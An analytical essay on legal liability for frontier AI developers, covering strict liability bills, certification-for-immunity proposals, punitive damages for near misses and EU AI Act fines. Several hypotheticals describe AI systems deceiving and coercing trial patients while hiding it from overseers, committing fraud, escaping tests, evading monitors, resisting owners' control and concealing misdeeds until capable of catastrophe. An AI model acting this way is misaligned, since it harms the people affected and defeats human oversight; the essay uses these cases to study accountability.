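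Developers' ability to raise prices also depends on competitors facing the same costs. Weil concedes that developers might move to countries with weaker rules. They would still be liable for injuries in the countries they had left, but victims might struggle to collect, so Weil suggests treaties under which each country's courts would enforce the others' judgments.

Misuse by customers divides the two sides more deeply. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) compares AI to railways, electricity and the telephone. Someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. Ball argues that AI will underlie nearly everything people do, so making developers pay for misuse would come close to charging them for the harms of civilisation. He imagines a world of apes in which one person finds a spring whose water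 gives human intelligence, and starts selling it. If sellers were liable for everything that anyone later did with that intelligence, nobody would keep selling the water for long.

Ball's own paper contains evidence of a weakness in the comparison with utilities. It lists watching for illicit requests and making models harder to trick among the safety tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. A developer that hosts its own model can read a request and refuse it, whereas a power company can't tell whether a customer is using electricity for something harmless or harmful. Weil similarly argues that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, while developers are already building safeguards that separate good uses of AI from bad ones. Ball's analogy fits better when a developer has released its model for anyone to download and can no longer see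 how people use it.

Ball is right that a liability rule needs a limit, because a model contributes slightly to a vast number of human actions. If a burglar asks a chatbot for a bus timetable, the developer shouldn't pay for the burglary. The abnormally dangerous activities doctrine has such a limit, since it covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous.

Weil points out that strict liability has no compliance rules, so small firms would have no compliance paperwork that might differ from state to state. Ball adds that claimants tend to pursue the richest company involved, however small its part. If a start-up's agent causes harm while running on a large developer's model, they will pursue the large developer.

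The greater danger is that strict liability would burden small firms too lightly. In the running example, a developer with $100 million in assets expects to pay $2 million a year for operating the unsafe model, while a rich competitor expects to pay $200 million for the same risk. Over time, the most dangerous work could move to the companies least able to pay for an accident.

### A model bill for catastrophic harm

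State legislators who want to try strict liability could start from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill published in July by a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges wouldn't have to extend the doctrine themselves. Developers would be strictly liable only for "catastrophic harm", which means any of the following:

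- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, or of anything else whose failure would have a debilitating effect on the state

The deaths or injuries can happen in one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. Property damage also adds up over twelve months. Disruption has no numerical threshold, so courts would have to decide what counts as significant.

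The $10 billion accident in the running example would probably qualify. But if at most a tenth of the loss were property damage and the rest were lost business, the accident would not meet the property threshold, and victims would have to show that it had disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't list the kinds of loss that a claimant can recover, so it is unclear whether a shop that lost a week's income in a blackout would have a claim.

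The bill covers a company only if it has carried out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a measure of the computing power used, and develops or controls a frontier model. The threshold is in square brackets, so a state could choose a different one. The bill defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing harm on the scale described above. A model that has just caused such harm plainly meets the second part of this definition.

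The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), applies the computing threshold to the model, whereas the bill applies it to the company. Under the bill, a developer that has crossed the threshold once is also liable for its smaller models, if they are capable enough. That seems the better rule, because small models keep becoming more capable. Ball estimates that AI algorithms become around 400% more efficient each year, and notes that the first "reasoning" models escaped many thresholds that lawmakers had written before such models existed. However, a company that has always stayed just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations would still escape the rule, even if its model were as dangerous as one that used more.

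The bill exempts everyone else in the chain, including deployers, resellers, cloud providers, users and universities, unless a frontier developer controls them. Those exempted can still be liable under other law. A developer cannot defend itself by showing that a customer misused the model or that the model acted on its own. The Institute's summary gives help with making a bioweapon as an example of the harm at issue. Ball would object that the bill has no exception for help a criminal could easily have found elsewhere. A legislature could add one without weakening the bill much.

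The bill would let victims sue individually or as a group within six years of discovering their injury. Contract terms that force them into arbitration would have no effect. State attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more where critical infrastructure was involved. The bill would also cancel any indemnity clause that makes a deployer cover a frontier developer's liability, so a rich developer could no longer use one to avoid paying for the safeguards.

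The bill's biggest omission is a requirement that developers hold insurance or a minimum of assets. Without one, the developer with $2 billion would still decline the safeguards. The bill leaves negligence claims available, but they would not change that decision, because the developer would lose the same $2 billion whichever claim succeeded.

### Just below a threshold

Suppose a careful developer's model destroys $990 million of property. Under the model bill, the developer owes nothing, and the victims must rely on negligence and product liability law. Another $20 million of damage would make the developer liable for the whole $1.01 billion. The developer therefore has a very strong incentive to prevent that last $20 million of damage, but no incentive to go beyond reasonable care in preventing accidents that would clearly stay below the threshold.

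Adding up harm over twelve months closes part of the gap, because a developer that caused ten accidents of $110 million each in that time would still be liable. It might also make the bill apply more widely than its title suggests. If courts accepted that a developer's chatbots had caused 100 separate deaths in a year, including suicides, every family could claim without proving fault. But each family would have to show that the same developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths, and strangers or the developer would hold most of the evidence. The parties could dispute the 100th death for years, and all the other claims would depend on the result.

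The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion bill, would help victims of accidents below the thresholds by treating frontier models as products, though victims would have to prove a defect. An earlier plan from the Institute (2024) had a middle tier, in which courts would presume that the developer of a somewhat less capable model had been negligent unless it proved otherwise. The 2026 bill has no such tier. Applying such a presumption to accidents below the thresholds would make the drop in protection less steep, because the victim of a $990 million accident would no longer have to reconstruct the developer's testing.

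A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, avoids the problem by basing liability on what the model did instead of how much damage followed. Weil describes a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Under SB 358, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Even a single victim with a small loss could sue. But many torts depend on a state of mind, which a model may not have. Under the bill, courts would presume that the model had whatever intention they would infer from a human who behaved the same way, and the developer could try to rebut that presumption.

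### Immunity in exchange for certification

Ball would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they accept private oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could voluntarily join one, and those that did would face a yearly audit. In return, a certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.

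Ball has other reasons besides the comparison with utilities. Only about half the money paid out in American tort litigation reaches victims, compared with about 85% in the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines. Most cases settle or fail before trial, so they leave little precedent. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care centres and others unable to afford or even find insurance. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set the American AI industry back many months in its competition with China, and would prefer specialists to write the first serious standards.

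Some of these complaints apply less to strict liability than to negligence. Under strict liability, juries do not set a safety standard, because liability does not depend on whether the developer took care. Litigation would still be costly, and damages would still be uncertain.

The immunity would not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would not affect consumer protection or civil rights law. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from a test and defrauds people online. Ball is open to limiting the immunity to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Above that, a certified developer might get only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, or no protection.

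Victims of misuse would lose the most. If a customer used a certified model to attack a hospital, the patients could sue the developer only for serious misconduct. They could also sue the attacker, who might have no money or never be caught. The immunity would be harder to apply when an agent causes serious harm while carrying out an innocent request. No customer has misused the model, so the immunity should not apply, but the developer would have a strong incentive to blame the customer's instructions.

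Immunity also makes the certifier's judgment far more important. Suppose the rich developer is strictly liable and three-quarters of the risk comes from misuse. With immunity for misuse, the safeguards save it $25 million a year instead of $100 million, so it won't spend $30 million on them unless the certifier requires it to.

A certifier that does insist on safeguards could succeed where liability fails, because it can require them even from a company that could never pay for an accident. But the company has to want the certificate. If all the risk comes from misuse and negligence claimants win two cases out of three, the developer with $2 billion expects to pay about $27 million a year without safeguards. Joining would cost it $30 million plus the certifier's fees, so it stays out. Under strict liability it would expect to pay $40 million, so it would join if the fees were below $10 million.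 Ball's offer would therefore attract more developers if strict liability were the alternative. The two proposals could work together, though victims of misuse would go uncompensated and the developer would still ignore the remaining $100 million of harm.

### Which bills grant immunity

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, came closest to Ball's design but did not become law. Connecticut has adopted a much weaker version in *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with Lori Trahan among the co-sponsors. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in 2025. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes another approach, Illinois's SB 3444.

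| Measure | What the developer does | What it gets in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Obtains a certificate from a state-approved private body | A defence or a presumption of reasonable care, depending on the draft, in injury and property cases |
| Connecticut's law | Volunteers for verification in a pilot programme | No immunity, but it may show the result to the court in private injury and property cases |
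| FRONTIER Act | Hires a licensed verifier, if it is very large | Nothing; the verifier gets immunity |
| RISE Act | Publishes documents on the model's design and limits | Immunity for errors when professionals use the model to serve clients |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Publishes safety and transparency reports | Protection from liability for catastrophic harm, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly |

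Connecticut's pilot will run from October 2027 to March 2031 with at most five verifiers. A developer can use its verification as evidence only if the injury falls within the risks the verifier examined. It can't do so if it was reckless, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction, and it can never use the evidence against the state. The benefit is modest but could matter in a close case. If a certificate reduced victims' success rate from four in five to two in three, the developer with $2 billion would no longer have a financial reason to install the safeguards. The law would then do harm if verifiers failed to notice that the safeguards were missing.

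The FRONTIER Act would make verification mandatory for developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Because verification is mandatory, the Act doesn't need to offer developers immunity. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, a question about the activity itself that courts avoid in negligence cases. States could no longer impose their own transparency, verification or incident-reporting duties on developers in this area. They could probably still adopt strict liability, because a duty to compensate victims doesn't fall into any of those categories.

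Under the same bill, victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier that had approved the model only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Some protection makes practical sense, because a small organisation that might owe $10 billion would probably refuse the work. But the immunity removes one of the few financial penalties for approving a dangerous model.

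Unlike the other federal bill, the RISE Act shields developers. If a doctor relied on a model's mistaken advice, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless or worse. The developer would not need to have the model certified to get this protection. The argument for the shield is that a trained professional can catch the model's errors. That argument will become less convincing as models outperform the professionals who are supposed to check them.

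SB 3444 is almost the reverse of the Future of Life Institute's bill. Its definition of critical harm includes the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and at least $1 billion of property damage, but reaching those figures would protect the developer instead of making it strictly liable. In the running example, a rich developer that published its reports and was merely careless would pay nothing for the $10 billion accident, so the safeguards would save it no damages. Ball's suggested cap makes more sense because it withdraws protection from the largest accidents, which developers already have the least reason to prevent.

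### Who chooses the certifier

The main objection to private certification, summed up in Weil's title *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that developers would choose and pay the organisations that judge them, and a strict certifier could lose business to a lenient one. Ball wants certifiers to compete so that they find cheaper and better methods, but they could also compete by requiring less of developers. Makers of electrical appliances choose their testers too, but appliance buyers want the tests to be real, whereas a certificate that brings immunity is valuable to an AI developer however lax the certifier was.

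Good experimental evidence shows that this problem is serious and can be reduced. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own auditors. Those auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. A lenient AI certifier would be harder to expose, because judging whether a model is safe is far harder than measuring emissions.

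Supporters reply that the government can take away a certifier's licence. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when the proposal came out, praises the FRONTIER Act for allowing this when a verifier's work proves unreliable in practice. Under Ball's harsher version, every developer that used the certifier would also lose its immunity, which would give cautious developers a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lenient.

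Catastrophes are too rare for regulators to identify lenient certifiers from accidents alone. If a certifier approved unsafe models for four clients, each with a 2% chance of an accident every year, the first accident would take about twelve years on average. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this. Without waiting for an accident, officials could order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings, and could revoke its licence if it lost its independence or departed from its approved methods. They would also write rules on conflicts of interest. But developers would still choose their verifiers, and the government might hesitate to close one down if only two or three others could take on its clients. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, would address the problem more directly.

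Eastland reported that the Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability rules. That preference gives it reason to oppose both a federal liability waiver, which would remove some of those rules, and a new strict liability statute. The administration could still support narrower protection, such as the immunity in the RISE Act.

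## Setting damages when harm goes untraced or exceeds a company's assets

Strict liability doesn't help victims who never learn whose model harmed them, or whose losses exceed the developer's assets. A court could respond by awarding more than the victim's loss in the cases it does hear.

### The multiplier rule

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award extra damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If injurers pay for only a share p of the harms they cause, the damages for a harm of size h should be h/p. The injurer then pays h/p with probability p, so the average payment per harm is h.

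Suppose mistaken cancellations cost five guesthouses $20,000 each, the law allows claims for financial loss, and only one owner finds out which developer trained the model. Under the rule, that owner receives $20,000 in compensation and another $80,000 in extra damages. The developer pays for all the harm it caused, but the other four owners receive nothing.

In the running example, a rich developer whose victims trace one accident in five saves only $20 million a year by installing the $30 million safeguards. Raising the award from $10 billion to $50 billion restores the saving to $100 million. But at that tracing rate, the developer needs at least $15 billion in reachable assets before the safeguards are worth buying, compared with $3 billion if victims always traced the accident.

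The court must also know p, the chance that a victim collects, which may depend on how the developer behaves. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, notes that better behaviour usually lowers the chance of punishment, so a multiplier based on the average chance can be too high. Suppose victims collect from careless developers three times in ten and from careful ones once in ten, and courts multiply every award by five because the average is one in five. If safeguards reduce the harm a developer causes from $200 million a year to $100 million, they reduce its expected payments from $300 million to $50 million, assuming it has the assets to pay. The developer would therefore be willing to spend up to $250 million a year on safeguards worth $100 million to society.

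### Why American courts don't follow it

American courts can already add punitive damages to compensation, but usually only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. A developer that did neither can still escape most claims because harm is hard to trace to its model. Calandrillo (2012) finds no economic justification for requiring such conduct, since a company that avoids liability is equally underdeterred whether it was lucky or hid what it did.

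The US Supreme Court has also limited the size of awards. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver it covered, then suggested after he lost at trial that he put his house up for sale. Utah's courts awarded him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. Utah's supreme court relied partly on testimony that such hidden conduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The multiplier relies on the same reasoning, and applying it literally to the $1 million in compensation would have justified $50 billion. The US Supreme Court said that the rarity of punishment had little to do with the harm the couple had suffered, and overturned the award. Polinsky was among those who had filed a brief urging it to do so.

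The Court added that few awards of extra damages will survive if they are ten or more times the compensation, and that the limit may be an equal amount where the compensation is already substantial. Under the multiplier rule, the ratio of extra damages to compensation is (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that a victim collects. A limit of nine to one therefore blocks the full multiplier when victims collect less than one time in ten, and a limit of one to one blocks it when they collect less than half the time. The guesthouse owner's ratio of four to one might be acceptable. The Court also recognised that a higher ratio might be necessary when an injury is hard to detect, which would be the best argument for a victim of an untraced AI accident.

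*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is another obstacle to a damages multiplier, which charges a developer for harm to people who are not parties to the case. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked jurors to think about all the other smokers who had died. The Supreme Court held that jurors may consider harm to other people when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, but may not punish a defendant directly for that harm, because the defendant has no chance to contest those people's claims.

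### Charging for near misses

Multiplying the damages for a catastrophe is pointless if the catastrophe bankrupts the developer. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in near misses, which are incidents whose harm was small enough to pay for but that could easily have been catastrophic. The extra damages would cover the expected cost of disasters too large for the company or its insurers to pay for, including those that would leave no working courts or no survivors.

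Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. A court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Dividing that loss among the hundred patients adds $20 million to each one's $100,000 in damages.

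In the running example, victims could never collect $8 billion of their loss. With a 2% chance of that loss each year, the developer ignores $160 million a year in expected harm. Suppose its model also has a near miss once every two years on average. If each near miss carries $320 million in extra damages, an amount the developer can pay, its expected annual liability rises by the missing $160 million, from $40 million to the full $200 million.

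The multiplier rule applies here too, so the amount per near miss is the annual figure divided by the chance of a near miss that year. Weil omits this step in the figures for the drug trial. Charging $2 billion once is enough only if the trial was certain to go wrong in this way. If the chance was one in two, the total should be $4 billion, or $40 million in extra damages for each patient.

The table compares two precautions, assuming the extra damages stay at $320 million per near miss. The safeguards halve both near misses and catastrophes, while a patch halves only the near misses. The figures leave out the small harm that near misses themselves cause.

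| Per year | Neither | Safeguards | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Expected number of near misses | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected damages for the catastrophe | $40 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Expected extra damages for near misses | $160 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Developer's expected liability | $200 million | $100 million | $120 million |
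| Expected harm from the catastrophe | $200 million | $100 million | $200 million |

The developer installs the safeguards because they save it $100 million, exactly what society gains. But the patch saves the developer $80 million and does nothing about the catastrophe.

### The incentive to suppress small incidents

In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes a developer whose tests reveal that a model is dangerous. The developer could cheaply train away the particular behaviour it noticed, but this almost certainly wouldn't fix the underlying problem. It could also retrain the model from an earlier version, which would cost more, or wait until researchers understand such models better, which would cost the most.

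A developer that had already used the patch would still install the $30 million safeguards, because they would save it another $60 million. But it would refuse a $70 million precaution with the same effect, even though society would gain $100 million from it. It could also suppress near misses without any technical change, by settling with victims before a court examined how much worse the incident could have been.

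Weil's answer is in the formula for the damages. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, sets a claimant's punitive damages, S, at:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm for which victims could never collect compensation. C<sub>P</sub> is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause, so the first fraction is the claimant's share of that harm. E<sub>P</sub> measures how far preventing this kind of injury also prevents the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

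The first fraction removes much of the reward for the patch. Halving the near misses halves C<sub>T</sub> but leaves N at $160 million, so the damages for each near miss double to $640 million and the developer saves nothing. Weil acknowledges that this protection fails if the patch eliminates near misses altogether, because then nobody can sue and the developer saves the whole $160 million. The protection also weakens if near misses become so rare that the damages for each exceed what the developer can pay. If they fell to one every 25 years, damages would be $4 billion each time. The developer could pay only half, and would save $80 million a year.

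Juries might not apply the fraction correctly either. Weil suggests they could estimate C<sub>T</sub> largely from the harm the system had done, since its developer would presumably withdraw it after the failure. But then the award would be the same whether the near miss had been likely or a fluke, and the patch would again be profitable.

The second fraction puts more of the damages on the incidents most closely related to a catastrophe. Suppose half the developer's near misses involve an agent evading its monitors, with a measure of 1, and the other half involve clumsy errors, with a measure of 0.2. If the ordinary damages are the same, the extra damages are about $533 million for an evasion and $107 million for an error. This gives the developer more reason to prevent evasion, but the total stays at $160 million a year because the fraction only moves damages between kinds of incident.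 If one cheap patch suppressed both kinds equally, the weighting would not discourage the developer from using it.

In a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024), Weil describes a stricter rule, under which punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to further reduce the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If the cheapest fix were a patch that did nothing about the catastrophic risk, there would be no punitive damages. The developer would gain nothing from the patch, but it would also lose its reason to install the safeguards.

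### Could a court estimate the link?

A court would need to know how much a precaution against the small harm would have changed the risk of a disaster that never happened. Experts could try to measure this by applying the obvious patch to a copy of the model and running the copy through simulated disasters. If the copy stopped deceiving patients but still tried to disable its monitors as often as before, the link between the two risks would be weak. The test would be reliable only if the simulations resembled the real danger and the model behaved in them as it does in use, and both are hard to establish.

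A jury could probably tell from such evidence that evading a monitor is a worse sign than double-booking a hotel. But it could not reliably distinguish a measure of 0.2 from one of 0.4, even though that difference might nearly double the damages for that kind of incident. A legislature could make the task easier by defining a few broad categories of incident, each with its own weight.

N matters even more than the weights, because a developer that makes a catastrophe less likely gets credit only if the jury notices the reduction. Weil suggests estimating, for each route to disaster, the probability that the model is capable of it and the probability that a capable model would take it. Adding up the expected harm from each route gives a minimum estimate of the total, since evaluators will miss some routes.

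### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a rule that avoids these estimates. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, Hanson considers a model that improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. So many things have to go wrong in this story that near misses should be much more common than the disaster. Hanson would therefore make liability strict and increase it as an event comes closer to the full story:

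D = (M + H) × F<sup>N</sup>

D is the damages and H is the harm to victims. M, which is above zero, and F, which is above one, are numbers that policymakers choose. Here N is a count of how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
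- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owner

Suppose M is $1 million and F is 2. A general-purpose agent that does $10 million of harm by mistake meets two conditions, so its developer owes $44 million. If the agent also deceived people, stole from them and resisted its owners, it meets five conditions, and the developer owes $352 million. If it met all eight, the developer would owe about $2.8 billion, which is more than the developer in the running example has.

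Hanson dislikes policies that depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, and wanted a rule that would work tolerably well whether the risk was high or low. Weil counters that Hanson's formula is arbitrary, that it gives every condition equal weight, and that several conditions are matters of degree. A jury would still need considerable discretion to decide whether a system had been "improving itself". Developers can also use patches to lower their expected damages more easily under Hanson's formula than under Weil's, because the damages for a given incident don't rise when incidents become rarer. Halving the number of incidents that meet five conditions therefore always halves what the developer expects to pay for them.

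Even so, Hanson's approach is more practical for a first statute. Jurors can decide whether an agent stole something, but would struggle to tell whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% or 0.02%. Legislators would still have to debate the risk when choosing M and F, but that debate would happen once instead of in every trial.

### Tiny probabilities and disagreement about them

In the drug-trial example, such a decision determines whether each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages (at 0.2%) or $2 million (at 0.02%). Experts' estimates of the danger of AI differ by far more than a factor of ten, and each side in a lawsuit would hire its own experts.

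Weil has several replies. Jurors already put a price on pain and suffering, which is no easier to measure. They would only have to decide how risky a reasonable developer would have thought one system was when deciding whether to train or deploy it, not how likely AI is to destroy humanity. They would also know how that system had failed, whereas a regulator must judge the risk beforehand. Errors in individual awards are acceptable if they cancel out, because a developer responds to the amount it expects to pay.

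That last reply works for a developer that can pay any award. Suppose nine juries in ten find no risk of catastrophe and the tenth finds a 20% chance. The average is the correct 2%. But the tenth jury's award is $3.2 billion, and the developer in the running example has only $2 billion, so it expects to pay $100 million a year for near misses instead of $160 million. Judges who review excessive awards would lower the average further, since they would reduce high awards without raising low ones. The Supreme Court complained about the "stark unpredictability" of punitive damages in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008).

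Unpredictable awards may also lead companies to spend on lawyers instead of safety. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suspects that companies would find powerful legal teams the less risky investment. Lawyers who defeated half of the near-miss claims would save the developer $80 million a year, as much as the patch does. Trout would instead charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts. Juries wouldn't have to make the estimate, and the fee wouldn't depend on near misses, but the experts would have to judge the risk before anything had gone wrong.

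Some developers may doubt the risk of catastrophe. They would still respond to near-miss damages if they expected juries to award them, but they would consider the patch enough. Weil relies on insurers to be more cautious than these developers.

### Catastrophes that arrive without warning

Weil acknowledges that near-miss damages can't deter a catastrophe if the developer expects no near miss before it. A very capable model might behave well until it could do enormous harm, or might hide its smaller misdeeds so well that nobody sued. Weil thinks many systems would first reveal that they were dangerous, either because they had narrow goals and no reason to avoid being caught, or because they tried to seize power and failed.

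Damages for near misses can make safeguards worth their cost to the developer even if near misses are rare. The safeguards already save the developer $20 million a year in expected damages for the catastrophe, so they need to save only another $10 million a year. If near misses happened once a century, each would cost the developer all of its $2 billion, and halving their frequency would save the $10 million. A precaution with the same effect that cost $90 million a year would need a near miss about every 14 years. If near misses were rarer, the money would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from other developers, which Oxford Law Blogs suggests should jointly cover damages that one of them can't pay.

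### What a legislature would have to change

State courts could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but Weil doesn't expect them to. They have ignored Polinsky and Shavell's advice for decades, perhaps because many judges also see these damages as a way to express society's disapproval. Courts have sometimes taken account of harm that a claimant narrowly escaped, but charging a company for a catastrophe that threatened everyone would be new, and they couldn't easily make an exception for AI alone. They also can't announce a rule before a suitable case reaches them. A statute could set the rule in advance, which would give developers a reason to be careful before the first near miss.

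The statute would also have to address how the law values deaths. In almost every American state, damages for a death don't include the value of the life to the person who died. Relatives can claim for their own losses, but a sudden and painless extinction would leave no relatives, so damages would be zero if the rule were strictly applied. US regulators value a life at around $10 million, and Weil thinks courts could use that figure too.

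The constitutional limits would be harder to remove. The damages in Weil's drug trial are 200 times the compensation, far above a single-digit ratio. A clear statute would give developers fair notice, and Weil thinks that might satisfy the Supreme Court. But fair notice wouldn't remove the limit in *Philip Morris*, which allows courts to weigh potential harm only if it threatened the claimant. If a model had carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, a claimant could count only the risk to their own life, which comes to $10 if a life is valued at $10 million.

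Deterrence depends on how much the developer pays, whoever receives it, so the proposal doesn't require huge payments to individual claimants. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil would let legislatures send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, and Hanson would also spread much of the money more widely. Claimants would need to keep enough to make suing worthwhile, because the developer pays nothing for a near miss if nobody sues.

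## Using fines based on revenue

A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule even if the breach harmed nobody and nobody sues. The state keeps the money, whereas damages go to a victim who has proved a loss. Fines require a rule that covers the conduct and a regulator with enough staff and legal power to prove a breach.

Fines based on revenue can influence a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe. Without safeguards, the accident in the running example happens about once in fifty years, and the developer can lose at most $2 billion. A regulator could impose a fine of $300 million, which the developer could afford, in any year without an accident. If the regulator investigated only after the catastrophe, the fine would not deter the developer, because it would already have lost everything. The state would also be competing with the victims for the same $2 billion.

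Fines can also penalize developers for losses that are too small to sue over. Suppose a booking chatbot's mistakes cost 100,000 guesthouses $50 each. No owner would hire a lawyer to recover $50, but if a rule covered such mistakes, a regulator could address the whole $5 million loss in one investigation. The owners would not get their $50 back.

### The EU's power to fine developers

The main revenue-based fine for developers is in the EU's AI Act. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It covers four kinds of conduct:

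- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- ignoring a request for information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested
- refusing to give the Commission access to a model so that it can evaluate it

The rules require every provider to document its models. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A developer that left out the safeguards in the running example could well be breaking that duty, but one whose chatbot cancelled the wrong hotel booking probably wouldn't be.

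The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so it faces some of the same difficulties as a claimant in a negligence case. But it has much better access to evidence. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow it to demand a model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), and as much access as the developer's employees have.

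When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, whether the amount is proportionate, and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. No formula links the fine to the harm. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten, not counting time spent in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

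A 2026 amendment added a separate power over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*). The new *Article 75c* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue if a company disobeys an order to correct a breach. The money goes into the EU's general budget.

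### How often a regulator must punish breaches

Suppose the developer in the running example has $10 billion in annual revenue and faces fines but no damages. The maximum fine is 3% of revenue, or $300 million. Let q be the chance that a regulator punishes the developer for a year without safeguards. Leaving out the safeguards costs q × $300 million on average, so the $30 million safeguards are worth buying only if q is at least 10%.

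A start-up with $500 million in revenue and an equally dangerous model would not buy the safeguards, even if the regulator caught it every time. Three per cent of its revenue is $15 million. A euro is worth more than a dollar, so the alternative maximum of €15 million applies, but that is still well below the cost of the safeguards.

| Annual revenue | Maximum fine | Lowest punishment rate at which the safeguards pay |
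|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $3 billion | 1% |
| $10 billion | $300 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | $30 million | 100% |
| $500 million | €15 million | none |
| Nothing | €15 million | none |

These rates assume that the Commission always imposes the maximum fine. If it fined the developer with $10 billion in revenue only 1% of that, it would have to punish 30% of breaches.

The table's figures also apply only if the Commission imposes a separate fine for each year. If it imposed a single fine for a five-year breach, the developer would have saved $150 million on safeguards and would pay at most $300 million. That fine would deter the developer only if it expected at least a 50% chance of being punished. After ten years, the savings would equal the maximum fine.

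Daily penalties would solve this problem for a large company once the Commission had ordered it to install the safeguards. The developer with $10 billion in revenue would owe up to $1.4 million a day for refusing, while the safeguards cost about $82,000 a day. But the start-up would owe at most about $68,000 a day, so refusing would still be cheaper. The Commission would have to restrict or withdraw the start-up's product instead.

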